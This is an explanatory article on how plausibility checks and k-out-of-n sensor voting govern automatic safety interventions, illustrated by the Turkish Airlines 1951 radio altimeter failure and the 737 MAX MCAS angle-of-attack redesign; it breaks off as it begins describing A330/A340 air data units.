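# Sensor voting and plausibility checks before automatic safety interventions

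## How one bad reading triggers a safety system, and how cross-checks stop it

Some safety systems act without waiting for a person. An airliner can push its own nose down to avoid a stall, and a car can brake before its driver has noticed an obstacle. These systems depend on sensors, which can fail when they ice up, corrode, or pick up a signal from another source. Engineers have two main ways to keep a wrong measurement from triggering an unnecessary action. A plausibility check tests whether a reading is believable. Sensor voting compares several channels (a channel is one sensor and the electronics that carry its reading to the decision logic) and lets the system act only if enough of them indicate that action is needed. Both methods can also block a necessary action, because a condition for acting may go unmet even when the danger is real.

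### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul stalled on approach to Amsterdam Schiphol Airport and crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's official accident report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traces the start of the accident sequence to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing a radio signal's trip down and back.

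The aircraft carried two radio altimeters, a left and a right, each with its own antennas. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed, took its height from the left one. It also had a landing mode, "retard flare", which closes the levers just before the wheels touch. That mode starts when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is in a speed mode, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one. As the crew left 2,000 feet for the final descent, the last three conditions held for ordinary reasons, and the left altimeter's reading of −8 feet met the first.

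The Dutch Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2009) puts the true height at about 1,950 feet when the recorded value jumped to −8. For most of the flight the recorder had shown 8,191 feet, the largest value it registered, even after the aircraft had descended below that height. The left channel had been wrong since shortly after take-off, and −8 had already appeared on the captain's display while the aircraft was still above 8,000 feet.

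The right radio altimeter and the pressure altimeter gave correct heights throughout the approach. The right autopilot, which used the right radio altimeter, therefore kept the aircraft on the glide path to the runway while the autothrottle held the engines at idle. At idle thrust, the autopilot could stay on the path only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft. Its speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the stall warning shook the control columns. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward and the captain took over, but during the handover the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover from about 350 feet.

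The bad reading was one of several causes of the crash. Air traffic control had lined the flight up close to the runway and above the glide path, so the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, and idle thrust looked right to them. They should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing for landing. Nobody was watching the airspeed. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes four similar incidents that came to light afterwards, in which the crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely.

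The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had reported a fault in itself, which it did not. The Board called this arrangement a relic of the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side. According to *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, the arrangement survived into a much later aircraft because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing to carry old designs forward under "grandfather rights".

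The crew could not have known this. In a study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) argued that the pilots had reason to think they were protected. They knew of trouble with the left altimeter and were flying on the right autopilot, whose computer has its own altimeter. No Boeing manual or pilot course mentioned that the autothrottle still used the left one.

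When the crew armed the speed brakes (panels on the wings that help the aircraft settle on the runway), an amber "do not arm" light came on beside the usual green one because the two altimeters disagreed. The crew moved the lever in and out of position three times, then carried on with the checklist. The disagreement was evidence that one altimeter was wrong, but the autothrottle did not use that evidence.

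### Why the altimeter passed its own test

The radio altimeter's computer labels its output in one of three ways. "Normal" means that the computer has found no fault and other systems may use the height. "Fail warn" means that it has found a fault, and a warning flag appears on the pilot's display. "Non computed data" means that the returning signal is too weak to use, which happens on every flight above the instrument's range. On the approach to Amsterdam, the computer labelled a reading of −8 feet "normal". Engineers call a wrong value that the electronics mark as good "valid erroneous data".

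Part of the explanation is that −8 feet was within the instrument's design range, although no aircraft can be at that height. The other part is that the computer was in working order. It passed its self-test after the crash, and the whole system worked when investigators connected the computer to the surviving receiving antenna and replaced the cables and antennas that the crash had wrecked.

A self-test checks only the unit that runs it, so it may miss an error that arises elsewhere. The manufacturer suggested "direct coupling", in which the signal passes straight from the transmitting side to the receiving side without reaching the ground. The computer would then correctly time a signal that had taken the wrong path, and testing the timing circuits would not reveal the fault. Direct coupling remains a hypothesis because the Board found no single root cause. The Board did establish that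 the antennas, cables and computer had each met their own certification standards, and that the failure rate calculated for the system did not account for how those parts could affect one another.

Boeing estimated that in 2008 there were 2,075 cases in which the display showed an error message or an altimeter did not work, and 456 in which one altimeter gave a wrong height with no warning. On those figures, about 18 per cent of the faults produced a wrong height that was marked as valid. This suggests that the self-test catches most faults but misses a substantial minority, and other systems then use those wrong readings.

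### The two errors

A false intervention is an automatic safety action when there is no danger. A missed detection is a failure to respond to a real danger in time. Flight 1951 belongs with the false interventions, although closing the throttles is a routine landing function, not an emergency protection. The mechanism is the same. One channel's reading crosses one threshold, and the system carries out an action that is correct in the last seconds of a landing but dangerous at 1,950 feet.

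Boeing had considered this risk five years earlier. In June 2004 its Safety Review Board discussed two cases in which negative radio heights had set off the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company concluded there was no safety problem. As the Dutch investigators understood it, Boeing reasoned that such an event was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to step in.

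In effect, Boeing was treating the crew as the second channel. The record gave this some support, since the Dutch Safety Board (2010) noted that crews with similar altimeter trouble had always managed to deal with it, apart from the Amsterdam accident. But people miss things too, especially when the machine is doing what they expect. On flight 1951, the thrust cut matched the crew's intentions for about 70 seconds. After that, as Dekker put it, the pilots had to discover a non-event, which was that the thrust did not come back up.

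### Four kinds of plausibility check

The simplest plausibility check is a range check, which rejects any value outside set limits. A lower limit just under the height the instrument shows on the ground would have rejected the reading of −8 feet. It would have accepted a reading of 20 feet, which is also false at 1,950 feet and would also have closed the throttles. Range checks work well for broken wires and dead sensors, whose output tends to sit at an extreme, but they miss wrong values that fall within the limits.

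A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it. The crew of flight 1951 had selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, or about 23 feet per second, so the aircraft needed about 84 seconds to lose 1,950 feet. A height reading that drops thousands of feet between samples must therefore be wrong. The check does not catch slow drift, and if a reading jumps and then stays at the new value, the next comparison shows no change, so the designer must decide how long to distrust the reading after a jump.

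A comparison check, or cross-check, compares readings from two or more channels before the system uses them. Boeing added one to the autothrottle, starting before the accident. Since 2006, new 737s with a Rockwell Collins autothrottle had come with a "comparator" that let the landing mode start only if the left and right radio heights differed by no more than 20 feet. The accident aircraft, which had an older autothrottle made by Smiths, was one of about 1,200 that could not run the new software.

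After the crash, Boeing first sent messages to airlines. A bulletin of 19 March 2009 advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully, which in Dekker's view left "a single-failure pathway in place". Hardware and software changes came slowly. In July 2009 Boeing told airlines to expect instructions for installing Collins software with the comparator. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012) gave operators of Collins-equipped aircraft three months to check their software and replace unsafe versions. The order covered 207 aircraft on the US register.

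Replacing the older autothrottles took even longer. The FAA's March 2014 proposal, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, identified the missing comparator as the reason one undetected false signal could cut the thrust. In August the FAA required the replacement on 497 US aircraft within 36 months. Some could therefore fly without the comparison until September 2017, more than eight years after the accident.

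In the Board's tests, the comparator could not always prevent the unwanted landing mode. The tests also showed that the Collins software could start that mode on heights labelled "non computed data", which it should have ignored. When two readings disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

A check against a physical model can sometimes catch a bad reading by testing whether it fits what other instruments and the laws of motion imply. Flight 1951 joined the approach path 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, about 170 feet above the standard glide path, which is at about 1,830 feet there. A computer that calculated the expected height from the distance to the runway would have gotten about 1,800 feet and rejected the radio altimeter's reading of −8 feet. The pressure altimeter could also have provided a check, because Schiphol lies almost at sea level on flat land,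 where height above the sea and height above the ground are nearly the same.

These checks use a different kind of measurement, so they can expose an error that two identical sensors share. However, they depend on a model of normal conditions. Over hills the two heights diverge, and the model may reject a true reading when conditions are abnormal and the safety system is needed.

### Voting, and what it does to the two error rates

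When several channels measure the same thing, the designer can set a voting rule. Under k-out-of-n voting, the system acts only when at least k of its n channels signal that it should. A two-out-of-three system, for example, needs signals from any two of its three channels. Elementary probability is enough to work out how each rule changes the two errors.

For a single occasion, such as one approach or one encounter with an obstacle, let p be the probability that a channel signals for action when there is no danger, and q the probability that it fails to signal when there is. Suppose all channels have the same p and q and fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as ice on every sensor at once, would violate the independence assumption.

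With one channel, the system intervenes falsely with probability p and misses a real danger with probability q. Under a two-out-of-two rule, both channels must signal danger before the system intervenes, so a false intervention requires two false signals together, which has probability p². Both channels detect a real danger with probability (1 − q)², so the system misses it with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q². A one-out-of-two rule has the opposite effect. Either channel can trigger a false intervention, which has probability 2p − p², and the system misses a danger only if both channels do, which has probability q².

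With two-out-of-three voting, a false intervention needs at least two false signals. For each of the three possible pairs, the probability that both are false and the remaining channel is correct is p²(1 − p). The probability that all three are false is p³, so the total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The system misses a danger when at least two channels miss it, and the same steps give a probability of 3q² − 2q³.

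In general, the false-intervention probability is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels out of n. The missed-detection probability is the same sum with q in place of p and j running from n − k + 1 to n, because the system fails to act when at least n − k + 1 channels miss the event.

The table takes p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, values that serve only as an illustration.

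| Voting rule | False intervention | with p = 0.001 | Missed detection | with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | p | 0.001 | q | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 2p − p² | about 0.002 | q² | 0.0001 |
| Two out of two | p² | 0.000001 | 2q − q² | about 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 3p² − 2p³ | about 0.000003 | 3q² − 2q³ | about 0.0003 |

Requiring two out of two channels to agree makes false interventions a thousand times rarer than with a single channel, but doubles missed detections. Accepting one out of two makes missed detections a hundred times rarer, but doubles false interventions. With only two channels, then, a designer can greatly reduce one error while modestly increasing the other, and must choose which to reduce. Two out of three makes both errors rarer than with a single channel whenever p and q are below one half, since 3p² − 2p³ is smaller than p for any p between zero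 and one half. It requires a third channel, which adds weight, wiring and maintenance.

The 0.000001 rate in one column applies each time there is no danger, which is nearly always, while the 0.02 rate in the other applies only when there is danger. Weighing one against the other requires knowing how often danger arises and how much harm each kind of error does.

Real channels are also less uniform than the table assumes. The accident aircraft's data for 1,143 flights before the crash contained 148 erroneous radio heights, of which pilots had reported only a few. Assuming three-hour flights, the Board calculated one failure every 23.2 flight hours, but cautioned that the data came from one aircraft. The flight recorder also covered the nine flights before the accident flight, and on two of them the left altimeter had triggered the same unwanted thrust cut.

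Nine flights are far too few for a reliable rate, but two false signals in nine flights is far more than one in a thousand. Comparing the two channels helps even when one is this unreliable. If the left channel gives a false signal on two flights in nine and the right on one in a thousand, the chance that both do so on the same flight is about 0.0002, provided that they fail independently.

Many systems need a number from their sensors as well as a yes or no. A common way to vote on numbers is mid-value selection, which uses the middle of three values and ignores the highest and lowest. Given readings of −8, 1,950 and 1,955 feet, it selects 1,950. The average would be 1,299, about 650 feet too low. The 737 had only two radio altimeters, so it could not use this method.

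### Stopping or carrying on after a fault

Voting rules also determine what a system can do once a channel has failed. After a fault, a fail-passive system withholds its action or disconnects without causing a dangerous disturbance, and leaves the task to a person or another system. A fail-operational system keeps working after the first fault.

Two channels alone normally make a system fail-passive, because a disagreement does not show which channel to trust. The autothrottle comparator works this way on a small scale. When the altimeters differ by more than 20 feet, the landing mode stays off, and the pilot can close the thrust levers by hand. A missed action does little harm here because pilots know how to land without the autothrottle, so a strict rule is an easy choice.

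With three channels, a system can become fail-operational. If one channel disagrees, the other two outvote it and the system continues on their reading. The system then has two channels left, and another disagreement will make it fail-passive unless the designer lets either channel trigger the action and accepts more false interventions.

A system can also be made fail-operational by giving it a main channel and a spare, and switching over when the main one fails. Boeing described the 737's altimeters this way when the Board asked whether crews should stop using the autothrottle after an altimeter failure in flight. The company answered that two identical systems back each other up, and that giving up the function would be too restrictive. This design handles every fault that the main channel detects in itself, but it doesn't protect against wrong data that is marked valid, because the system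 never switches to the spare.

A fail-passive design depends on someone being ready to take over. The certification practice the Board described accepts that systems will fail, provided the crew receive a timely, clear and unambiguous warning and can still act on it. On flight 1951, the earlier warnings concerned the landing gear, and only the −8 on the captain's display pointed to the altimeter. If the danger is real and no one can take over in time, switching off after a fault has the same effect as a missed detection.

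### Four positions on how much agreement to require

Designers, regulators and manufacturers have given four main answers to when a system may act. Some let it act only when two sensors agree, a rule Boeing adopted for MCAS, the 737 MAX function that trims the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grows too large. Others want three sources and a majority vote, so that one faulty sensor can neither trigger the protection nor disable it. In automatic emergency braking for cars, there is a case for acting on one credible sensor, because waiting for a second may use up the time in which braking would help. Tesla, in the dispute over whether cars need radar as well as cameras, has argued for relying on one type of sensor and making it good enough.

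## The case for acting only when two sensors agree: the 737 MAX redesign

Boeing adopted the two-sensor rule for MCAS after two crashes in which the system had acted on one sensor. The 737 MAX has larger engines than the generation before it, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In a few conditions outside normal flight, such as a tight turn at high speed or the approach to a stall, this makes the control column feel lighter in the pilot's hands than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected the feel with the MCAS software. The FAA (2020) explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack (AoA), is high, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The pilot then has to pull harder to raise the nose further, as the regulations require.

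MCAS works only while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees, so a full command takes about nine seconds. The angle of attack that triggers it varies with speed, and the FAA says the aircraft should never reach that angle in normal flight. MCAS is therefore rarely needed, but a sensor can fail on any flight.

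### The first version and the two crashes

The 737 MAX measures angle of attack (AoA) with two vanes that turn with the airflow, one on each side of the forward fuselage. An air data unit on the same side checks each vane's electrical circuit and sends the labeled angle to the flight control computers that run MCAS. The original software used only one AoA signal at a time to calculate the nose-down command, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel's review of the redesign. The left and right sides alternated in doing this, according to Satcom Guru's *Mid-Value Select (MVS)* (2021) by Peter Lemme, an avionics engineer who left Boeing in 1997.

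Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which allowed a less rigorous analysis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) attributes Boeing's failure to see the danger of relying on one source of AoA data to weaknesses in its safety assessment process. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed what would happen if MCAS acted wrongly several times in a row. The FAA's panel found that they judged this no worse than a single wrong action because they assumed that the pilot would fully trim out each one.

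Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently fitted a replacement AoA sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody noticed the error at the shop or at installation. Boeing's installation test would have exposed it, but the Indonesian investigators could not establish that the mechanics had done the test properly. The sensor's wiring was sound, so the air data unit labelled the wrong angles "valid", much as the radio altimeter at Amsterdam had labelled −8 feet "normal".

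MCAS did not compare the aircraft's two AoA sensors, so it trimmed the nose down in response to a falsely high reading from one of them. When a pilot countered with the electric trim switches, releasing them reset MCAS, and five seconds later it trimmed down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could add up to more than the pilots could hold with the control column.

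The same aircraft had behaved the same way the day before. That crew saw the nose-down trim return three times, switched off the electric trim and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no warning could work out what was happening and deal with it using existing procedures. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure as an interim measure. This measure relied on the crew as the second channel, as Boeing's earlier reasoning about the radio altimeters had.

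Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. According to EASA, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3 shortly after lift-off. The flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer. The crew did switch off the electric trim, but then reported that the hand wheel for moving the stabilizer was not working. The FAA later attributed the high forces on the wheel to a stabilizer far out of position and a very high airspeed.

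A range check would probably have rejected the reading of 74.5 degrees but accepted the plausible readings from a miscalibrated sensor. Comparing readings with the sensor on the other side of the aircraft can catch both faults.

### How the new software compares the sensors

In the redesign, each air data unit sends its angle-of-attack reading directly to both flight control computers, so neither computer relies on the other to relay it. If both readings are marked valid, each computer compares them. A difference of more than 5.5 degrees that lasts for a set time switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing calls this comparison the split-vane monitor, and it starts once the flaps are up.

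The monitor shuts down the entire Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS and also adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes in manual flight. The pilots get a caution light and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light, and mechanics must repair the fault before the aircraft's next flight.

When the two readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the software selects one value by mid-value selection. This method needs three values and there are only two sensors, so Boeing used the software's previous output as the third. The new output is whichever of the current left reading, the current right reading and the previous output lies in the middle. The previous output is initially set to zero.

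If both readings are above M, the middle value is the lower reading, and the output rises to it. If both are below M, the output falls to the higher reading. If M lies between them, the output does not change. Since MCAS acts on this output, which rises only as far as the lower reading, it can activate only after both readings have passed its trigger angle.

The FAA gives a narrower reason for using mid-value selection, which is that it suppresses a signal that oscillates without triggering fault detection. Suppose MCAS activates at 12 degrees, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the true angle is a steady 11. The right sensor reads 11, while the left one alternates between 8 and 14. The two always differ by 3 degrees, which is too little to trigger the monitor. Their average would alternate between 9.5 and 12.5 and would activate MCAS. Mid-value selection outputs 8 on the first reading,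 then 11 for as long as the left sensor keeps oscillating.

The third value comes from earlier readings, so it adds no evidence about the true angle and cannot help outvote a bad sensor as a real third sensor would. The software can only keep its earlier value until both sensors have moved.

Boeing also made the two computers check each other. Each one calculates the trim command itself and compares it with the other's output, and a mismatch totaling one second stops the faulty computer's commands. This check catches a failed chip in a computer, which comparing sensors would miss.

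Comparing the two flight computers caused a small false-alarm problem. During flight tests, a warning light came on because the computers were working from slightly different inputs. Boeing revised the software so that the standby computer switches to the operating computer's data sources when it checks the trim command. This reduces needless disagreements, but because both computers then use the same data, the comparison can reveal a computing error and not a bad sensor.

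### Why 5.5 degrees

Two healthy vanes rarely show the same angle. Their mechanical and electrical parts have tolerances, and because they sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, the airflow at each can briefly differ, for instance when the aircraft slips sideways. Boeing based the threshold on these two effects in flight with the flaps up. A tighter limit would have switched MCAS off when nothing was wrong, and a looser one would have let larger errors through.

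The cockpit alert has a different threshold. "AOA DISAGREE" appears on both pilots' main displays when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. The alert does not control MCAS. If the sensors differ by a steady 7 degrees, MCAS shuts down and the SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on to signal this, but the crew gets no message that the two AoA readings disagree.

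One plausible reason for the looser setting is that pilots must respond to the alert with the unreliable airspeed checklist, which includes steps they perform from memory. A needless alert would be a nuisance during a busy climb, whereas needlessly losing MCAS would have very little effect on the crew.

On the original 737 MAX, many pilots could not have seen the alert because an error in the display software tied it to an optional AoA gauge that their airlines had not bought. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard and found the mistake after the aircraft had entered service. EASA says the missing alert made matters worse in the accident scenarios. Even with the alert working, MCAS would have kept using the bad sensor, as the autothrottle did at Amsterdam.

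### What a wrong sensor does to the trigger

With the same illustrative trigger of 12 degrees, suppose the left sensor reads 5 degrees high and the right one is accurate. The output follows the lower reading, which is the accurate one, so MCAS fires at a true angle of 12 degrees, as it should. The original software, if it had been using the left sensor, would have fired at a true angle of 7 degrees, when the left reading passed 12.

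Now suppose that the left sensor reads 5 degrees low. At a true angle of 12 degrees it reads 7, and the output is also 7 even though the right sensor correctly reads 12. MCAS activates only when the left reading reaches 12, at a true angle of 17. The check causes this delay, which is a partial form of the missed detection that any two-out-of-two rule makes more likely.

In general, MCAS fires when the true angle reaches the trigger angle minus the lower of the two sensor errors, counting a low reading as a negative error. In his Satcom Guru article, Lemme compared mid-value selection with a simple average for five pairs of errors, with noise added. The table leaves out the noise and gives the true angle at which MCAS would fire under each method, beginning with the two cases above.

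| Left error | Right error | Left sensor alone | Average of the two | Mid-value selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 7 | 9.5 | 12 |
| −5 | 0 | 17 | 14.5 | 17 |
| +2 | −2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| +4 | −1 | 8 | 10.5 | 13 |
| +1 | −4 | 11 | 13.5 | 16 |
| +4 | +3 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |
| −4 | −3 | 16 | 15.5 | 16 |

Any figure below 12 is a false activation because it comes too early. Mid-value selection produces one only where both sensors read high. It never activates earlier than the average, and in several rows it activates later. In the third row, the average is exactly right and mid-value selection is 2 degrees late. Lemme still prefers mid-value selection because an average passes on half of any one sensor's swings and can cross the trigger on noise alone.

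A sensor that reads high also has a smaller effect as the angle of attack falls. MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position once the angle is well below the trigger. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that this happens at 10 degrees. If one sensor reads 5 degrees high, the output follows that sensor down and reaches 10 only when the true angle has fallen to 5. The nose-down trim stays in longer than it should, although MCAS adds no more.

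Mid-value selection alone prevents one high sensor from activating MCAS, even if it reads 60 degrees too high. But with one sensor stuck that high, the output would rise with the other sensor alone, and a later error in that sensor could trigger a false activation. The 5.5-degree monitor removes that risk by switching MCAS off. It also limits how late MCAS can activate when a sensor reads low. If the monitor used the cockpit alert's 10-degree threshold, one sensor could read 10 degrees low and MCAS would stay on, but it would not activate until the true angle reached 22 degrees.

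The monitor limits the difference between the two sensors, not their error. If one reads 9 degrees low and the other 4 degrees low, they differ by only 5 degrees, and MCAS activates at a true angle of attack of 21 degrees. Comparing the two sensors cannot detect an error they share.

### Why losing MCAS looked like the better failure

Several commenters on the FAA's proposed order for returning the aircraft to service, including the families of people killed on flight 302, wanted MCAS to stay available after a sensor failure. The FAA replied that, as a general principle of certification, a system must keep working after any single failure only if the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely without it. Other systems may be designed to switch off, and the FAA put MCAS in that group.

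With MCAS off at a high angle of attack, the stabilizer does not move and the pilot does not feel the extra resistance in the column. The pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. EASA found in its own flight tests that the 737 MAX needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stall demonstration and pitch control, but stays stable without it and can fly on and land safely.

Lemme prefers the same design because of the probabilities. In his account, losing MCAS is dangerous only if the aircraft also reaches a high angle of attack. An unwanted activation is dangerous without a second event, because the faulty sensor creates the supposed emergency by itself. He adds that the delay is most likely to keep MCAS from firing when the aircraft goes only slightly beyond the trigger angle, and recovery is then safe without it. If the aircraft goes far beyond that angle, both sensors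 will pass the trigger and MCAS will fire.

Lemme therefore thinks that MCAS needs to be only about as available as a single-sensor system would be. The new design falls slightly short of that standard for faults that pass as valid data, because such a fault in either sensor can now switch MCAS off. It exceeds the standard after an electrical fault, because it can lose either sensor and keep working.

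Most of this argument is specific to MCAS, because the aircraft rarely needs the system and has a trained pilot at the controls who can fly without it. The two accidents, which killed 346 people, show how much harm a false activation could do under the old design. A later section discusses how to weigh false activations against missed ones in general.

Some commenters suggested a simpler design, in which each flight control computer would use one sensor and the pilots would switch computers if something went wrong. The FAA rejected this because removing the comparison would again let one bad sensor activate MCAS. The design would also increase the pilots' workload and might require them to react unreasonably fast.

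### Where the two-sensor rule runs out

Because a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, the software has to give up a function that the good sensor could have supported. For this reason, the families, the British Airline Pilots Association and others asked the FAA to require a third AoA source. The FAA replied that an aircraft that can fly safely without MCAS does not need one.

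The rule also has an exception for electrical faults. If the air data unit detects one, such as a broken wire or a short circuit, it stops marking that sensor's readings as valid. The flight control computers then run MCAS on the other sensor alone, without the monitor or mid-value selection, so a single wrong reading can again trigger the system for the rest of that flight. The crew may not know this until the descent, when a check of the caution lights turns on the SPEED TRIM FAIL light.

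Treating the two faults differently has some logic, because an electrical fault shows which sensor is bad and a disagreement does not. But the British pilots' association and the Turkish civil aviation authority were among the commenters who objected to leaving MCAS available after certain sensor failures. Their objection is reasonable, because the main defence of the shutdown rule is that the aircraft does not need MCAS. If that is true, little would be lost by also switching it off after an electrical fault.

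The FAA considers the remaining danger very small. A second, independent failure would have to affect the other sensor on the same flight, go undetected by the air data unit and produce a falsely high angle, a combination the FAA calls extremely improbable. Even then, MCAS would act only once, by no more than 2.5 degrees, and the pilots could hold the aircraft with the control column alone. The FAA's engineers and pilots tested this case and found that it met the safety standards. The limits on repetition and force made the residual error acceptable, since on the original aircraft the same reading could have triggered repeated commands.

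A member of the public started the dispute over mid-value selection by raising the issue with the FAA, and later challenged Lemme's article. The commenter imagined a left sensor that suddenly reads almost 5.5 degrees high. The commenter argued that the output would hold at first, but once the crew manoeuvred and the left reading crossed the output, the output would follow the bad sensor upward and trigger MCAS early.

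Lemme was correct that the output would not follow the bad sensor up, as an example shows. Suppose that both sensors and the output are at 6 degrees when the left sensor jumps to 11. The new output is the middle value of the two readings and the previous output, so it stays at 6. If the nose then drops until the true angle is 1, the left sensor reads 6, the right sensor reads 1, and the output is still 6. When the nose rises again, the output stays at 6 until the right sensor passes 6. It then follows the right sensor, and MCAS activates at a true angle of 12.

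The commenter had a stronger point about the opposite fault, a sensor that reads low. Lemme agreed that MCAS would then activate late, but said this was intended, because both sensors must pass the trigger threshold. The commenter replied that the crew would get no warning of the fault, so they might rely on MCAS in a hard manoeuvre to avoid a collision and risk a stall when it failed to act in time. Lemme answered that neither Boeing nor the regulators treat MCAS as part of the aircraft's stall warning, and that a difference within tolerance is not a fault, so there is nothing to report. He agreed that there should be ways to detect a deteriorating vane.

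The sensor that reads low delays MCAS, and the pilots get no warning light. The harm is probably small, because a late MCAS should be no worse than none, and the regulators had tested the aircraft without MCAS. The FAA also tested the redesign with the two sensors up to 5.5 degrees apart and judged the result compliant and safe. It gave the commenter this conclusion but not the measurements.

### What the regulators concluded

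The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after a review of more than 20 months. Its evidence on how pilots would cope included realistic simulator flights by four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad. Each crew faced at least four failures from a list of seven, which included a sensor error below the 5.5-degree threshold, a 40-degree error, and a vane that broke off during take-off. The FAA accepted Boeing's finding that MCAS-related workload was the same as before or lower. Four crews is a small sample, but the new software gives pilots much less to do because they no longer have to stop a series of repeated commands.

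The Technical Advisory Board, drawn from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe transport research centre, had not taken part in the aircraft's original certification. Its pilots recreated the old failure in a simulator and found that controlling the nose took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switches. They also tested the new design with the sensors 5.4 degrees apart, just inside the limit. The simulator did not move and had no realistic background noise, so it could not reproduce all the pressures of a real cockpit. The board judged the new MCAS logic "safe and compliant".

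EASA also approved the return to service, in January 2021, after an independent review. It was satisfied that no single AoA failure could now cause a runaway stabilizer like the ones in the accidents, but it was less comfortable with how much else on the aircraft depended on the two vanes. Each pilot's instruments take their data from that pilot's side, so one bad sensor can still give one pilot a false stall warning and an unreliable airspeed reading. The new comparison protects MCAS but does not prevent these effects.

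The two agencies then disagreed about the stick shaker, the stall warning that rattles the control column. After simulator trials showed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed overloaded crews, EASA let them silence a false warning by pulling the stick shaker's circuit breaker. The FAA refused to add that step, arguing that pilots cannot easily reach the breakers from their seats, that they might pull the wrong one, and that the false warning does not make the aircraft harder to control.

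EASA also barred a class of approaches that require very accurate navigation, because its simulator trials had not fully shown that the aircraft could fly them accurately enough after an AoA or other air data sensor failed. It got Boeing to agree to an "AOA Integrity Enhancement", which was meant to make the AoA system more reliable and reduce the pilots' workload after a single failure. Boeing was to build it into the 737-10, a longer version of the MAX, and then fit it to the 737 MAXs already in service.

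## The case for three sources and a majority vote

According to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests* (2021), EASA originally pushed for a third angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX. The agency agreed to the aircraft's return after Boeing committed to developing a "synthetic" sensor that would draw on other flight data.

The two-vane MCAS has to switch off when its readings disagree. With a third reading, the system could usually identify the faulty one, ignore it and keep protecting the aircraft. Two-out-of-three voting therefore makes both wrong interventions and missed ones rarer.

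A third, accurate vane would let MCAS on the 737 MAX tolerate an error in one of the other two, if the software used the middle of the three readings. With the illustrative trigger of 12 degrees, if one vane read 5 degrees low, the middle reading would still be accurate and MCAS would activate at a true angle of 12 degrees. With two vanes it activates at 17. If one vane read 60 degrees high, the two-vane software would switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight, whereas MCAS would keep working with three vanes.

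A third vane adds little when the other two err in the same direction. If those two read 4 and 3 degrees low and the third is accurate, MCAS activates at 15 degrees, only one degree sooner than it would with the two bad vanes alone. If ice freezes two vanes at similar angles, they will outvote the good one, as discussed in a later section.

### Why fly-by-wire aircraft need it more

Because the 737 MAX flies safely without MCAS, the FAA accepted a design that switches it off. That reasoning is weaker for a fly-by-wire airliner, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to electrical signals from the pilot's stick. On the Airbus A330 and A340, the computers also keep the angle of attack below a limit, however far back the pilot pulls the stick.

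A falsely high reading is more dangerous on such an aircraft, because the computers may push the nose down and the pilot cannot cancel the command by pulling harder. Losing the data is also more serious, because the computers would have to fall back on a simpler way of flying with fewer protections, and the crew would have to adjust while their instruments disagreed. A two-out-of-two rule would be hazardous here because it would give up the function more often.

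### How the A330 and A340 checked angle of attack

The A330 and A340 carry three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which turn raw sensor signals into flight data. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, each unit has an air data part that supplies airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and an inertial part that measures acceleration and position. All three units feed the three main flight control computers.

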